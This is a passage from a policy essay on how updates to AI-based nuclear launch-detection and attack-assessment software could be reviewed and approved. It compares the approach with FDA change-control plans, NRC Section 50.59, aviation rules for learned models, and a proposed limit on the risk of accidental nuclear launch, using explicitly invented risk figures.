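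The traceability table would also be useful for nuclear attack warning. It would make it harder for a contractor to slip an unlisted change into a large release, and if something went wrong, investigators could find the test that should have caught the problem.

Keeping test data away from developers also transfers, and may be easier with launch data than with patient data. With thousands of new launches a year, a separate team could replace each test set before developers learned too much about it from the results. For simulated attacks, that team could withhold the simulator's settings from the developers.

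Reviewers can also set acceptance criteria before anyone knows the results, and refuse to release an update that fails to meet them. This may matter more in the military than in medicine, because the contractor, the buyer and the operators may all want the new version. The official who can refuse to release an update should not also be responsible for delivering it on time.

### The cost of not updating

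A detector that never changes can still get worse. Adversaries build new missiles, satellites wear out, and engineers find faults that they could repair. Known problems can also go unfixed for years. GAO criticised NORAD's computers as inadequate in 1978 and again in 1981. Su and colleagues describe how fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike could push governments to adopt AI more quickly. If official approval is very slow, commanders may look for a way round it.

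According to MeriTalk, the US, British and Canadian civil nuclear regulators called the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to their industry's slow and methodical way of making changes.

An example with invented numbers shows when speed is worth the risk. Suppose a detector would miss 10% of attacks, and engineers have a repair ready. If attacks come once in 1,000 years on average, a one-year review adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing an attack. Suppose also that 5% of repairs released without a full review contain a hidden fault that makes the detector miss half of all attacks, and that nobody finds it for ten years. Releasing the repair immediately then adds a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing an attack, so the review is worth the wait if it catches such faults. But if only 1% of quick repairs had such a fault, the added chance would be 1 in 20,000, and waiting would be more dangerous.

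A crisis can shift the balance toward releasing a quick repair. In a week with a 1% chance of attack, leaving the known fault in place adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a missed attack. Releasing the repair adds only a 1 in 4,000 chance that week, even if 5% of quick repairs contain hidden faults. An emergency route could allow the release, with permission that expired after a few weeks unless reviewers renewed it. However, these figures leave out false alarms, which are especially dangerous in a crisis.

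Developers can make such estimates with some confidence only for faults in launch detection, because they can measure how often their repairs cause new faults there. Advance approval is also safest for launch detection. It could cover changes such as updates that only make the detector faster. In an FDA example, a manufacturer retrains software that looks for cancerous lesions, and the new version processes images 20% faster. The manufacturer can release the update because it has shown that accuracy stayed the same. The developers of a launch detector could run the same kind of test on recordings, and saving even a few seconds would help the officers.

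### Checking the changes that a plan leaves out

The obvious way to govern the remaining changes is to approve them one at a time, as the Air Force does for nuclear weapon software. Reviewers would see the finished version, its test results and current intelligence about the enemy, so nobody would have to predict the change years ahead. They would still have no real attacks to test it on, but an identifiable official would have to accept that gap for each change and could not approve a series of changes unseen.

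Before that decision, engineers could run the old and new versions in parallel on live data, with officers acting only on the old version's reports. At 16 launches a day, the two versions would process about 2,900 launches in six months. If they disagreed on 2% of those launches, engineers would need to investigate only 58 cases to compare the versions. Engineers would also see the new version's false alarms before anyone relied on it. They would not see launches that both versions missed, and in peacetime they would not learn how either version performs in a real attack.

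Someone would also have to decide in advance what happens if the new version reports an attack and the old one doesn't. If officers can see the report, they may act on it, so the new version is already influencing decisions, but hiding it from them may mean they miss a correct warning.

A more lasting safeguard is to keep an older, simpler detector running unchanged and show its reports to officers separately. Suppose the old detector would catch 90% of attacks, and an update unexpectedly reduces the new one's sensitivity to 50%. If either detector can start a conference, the system still catches at least 90%. It also produces more false alarms, since each detector adds its own. Officers could limit the effect of these false alarms by letting one report start an evaluation but requiring more evidence for anything beyond it.

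This arrangement limits the damage from a bad update without anyone measuring the update's sensitivity to attacks. It protects less against an adversary, who can study the unchanged detector for years. It also can't last indefinitely, because an infrared detector built for one generation of satellites may be useless once those satellites are retired, and its rules may miss new missiles. A radar-only channel would be more independent, provided engineers didn't replace both channels at once. Officers would have to keep taking the old channel seriously, even after years in which the new one had usually been right.

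### Writing down the argument

Safety engineers often justify trusting a system with a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim to evidence and assumptions. For the retrained cloud detector, the main claim might be that the update does not make the country more likely to miss an attack. Three claims could support it: that the detector still finds launches in front of bright cloud, which engineers could test; that the attack rule has not changed, which they could check by inspecting the software; and that an older channel can still start a conference, which they could check by running an exercise.

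A safety case can combine different kinds of evidence, which is useful when no single test is enough. It also gives critics specific claims to challenge. The argument for the new attack rule would depend on an assumption about how an enemy would begin a war, and reviewers could ask intelligence analysts what supported it. But a safety case doesn't supply missing evidence, and its authors usually want the system approved, so somebody else should try to prove them wrong.

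The tests could come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, which recommends testing AI on data relevant to its actual use, simulating attacks on it, and observing operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Pentagon policy offices, US Strategic Command, the defence research agency DARPA and the nuclear weapons agency NNSA would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's digital and AI office would then apply it.

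The operator tests would be valuable, because a detector can pass every software test and still mislead an exhausted officer. However, Strategic Command would both use the technology and help examine it. The proposal also focuses on introducing AI and has no rule for deciding when an update needs a new assessment.

### How nuclear power plants make changes without asking

US nuclear power plants separate routine changes from serious ones differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, and each plant's owner keeps a safety analysis describing its equipment and the accidents it must withstand. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, allows an owner to change the plant without the NRC's permission if the change neither alters the technical specifications in the plant's licence nor meets any of eight criteria.

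Four of the criteria cover changes that would more than minimally increase how often accidents or equipment malfunctions happen, or how bad their consequences are. Two cover changes that could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new kind of result. The last two cover changes that would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and departures from the safety report's method of analysis. The owner must write down why a change meets none of the criteria and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

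Unlike a PCCP, this rule doesn't require anyone to list changes in advance. It would suit the replacement sensor, whose effects engineers can trace. Retraining might be a problem because it changes many parameters together, so engineers can't easily rule out a malfunction with a new kind of result. A strict reviewer might therefore send every retrained version for approval, including the one that ignores sunlit cloud. The new attack rule would almost certainly need approval.

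Owners can use the rule without a record of reactor disasters because they can analyse how an accident might develop from failures of pumps, valves and power supplies, which engineers can test and count. The rule still depends on known answers about the parts and failures that people can observe. It also concerns accidents, which don't adapt to a plant's latest modification. Launch detection comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, except that an opponent can adapt. For attack assessment, engineers can count failed computers and lost messages, but not mistakes about a real enemy's intentions.

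In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting owners use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase in risk is minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) gives the limits. A change would have to add less than 1 in 2 million per year to a reactor's estimated risk of core damage, and the total risk would have to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. A reactor at half the total limit could make about 100 changes of the largest permitted size before reaching it. The total limit would therefore stop small increases from adding up indefinitely, much as comparison with the original device does in a PCCP.

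The proposal would also let owners change some computer models without NRC approval, if the NRC had approved their process for checking such models. This is closer to a PCCP but would cover only low- or medium-risk models. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that the approach might be difficult for new reactor designs, which lack operating experience. It also noted that owners would need considerable judgement to decide whether a change left enough safety margin and layers of protection, and recommended that NRC staff audit those decisions early. An attack detector has no operating record with the event it is meant to detect, and nobody could reasonably class it as low or medium risk.

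These changes were still only proposed in late October, when a different rule became the first major reactor reform finalized under the same presidential order (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*).

### Learned software in aircraft

Aviation regulators have concentrated on models that stop learning before they enter service. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance likewise deals with frozen models. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to show that their data cover those conditions.

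Developers of a camera system that helps aircraft land might specify the range of runway widths, approach angles, weather and light. They can fly thousands of approaches, compare the system's outputs with the surveyed position of each runway, and see when it fails. Nobody disguises the runway to deceive the system. A landing system can therefore meet all four conditions, which aviation still relies on. The developers of a launch detector could define many of its operating conditions in the same way. For an attack detector, however, the opponent chooses some of the most important conditions and may choose ones that the developers left out.

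Aircraft engineers can also have a simpler program check a learned one and take over if it gives a dangerous command, keeping the aircraft within safe limits. This reduces the need to prove that the learned program is always right. It works because the simpler program can take a safe action, such as levelling the wings or abandoning a landing. An attack detector has no equally safe default. If a simple program overrules it and reports no attack, officers may miss a real one, and if it reports an attack, they may respond to a false one. The simple program could safely call for human evaluation if there were enough time.

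### A limit on accidental launch

Regulators could also set one risk limit for the whole nuclear command system instead of judging each software change separately. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that governments agree to keep the risk of accidental nuclear launch below a threshold such as 1 in 10 million per year. They take the idea from civil nuclear power, where the NRC set a benchmark in 1986 of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

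Such a limit leaves engineers free to choose how to meet it. Saltini and Pan borrow an NRC illustration in which the regulator requires a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet but doesn't specify a rip-cord or an automatic device. They argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop is more like specifying the rip-cord. Nobody has shown how much risk that promise removes, however reassuring it sounds.

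Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, a diagram of the steps that could lead from an error to a launch. Suppose a detector gives one false attack verdict per century, and three later checks each fail to stop it one time in 100. If the checks fail independently, the risk of accidental launch is 1 in 100 million per year, a tenth of the limit. But suppose one false verdict in 1,000 has a cause that defeats all three checks, perhaps because everyone is looking at the same realistic but false data. That adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, which is 100 times the limit.

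No feasible test could show which estimate was right. By the rule of three, demonstrating the limit directly would take 30 million years without an accidental launch. The event tree avoids that wait by estimating each step separately, but it still requires knowing how often people and machines fail together. An adversary could also cause several failures at once. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, and that even the lowest achievable risk may be too high. They think trying to quantify it would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

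The limit also covers only accidental launches. A detector that never reported anything would meet it, so a government would need a separate requirement for detecting real attacks.

Even if event trees can't give trustworthy estimates of total risk, engineers could use them to decide what to fix first. In the example, an update that halved the detector's false verdicts would halve the risk of accidental launch, while removing the shared cause would reduce it about a thousandfold. The money for a proposed update might therefore be better spent on a separate communication line or another kind of sensor.
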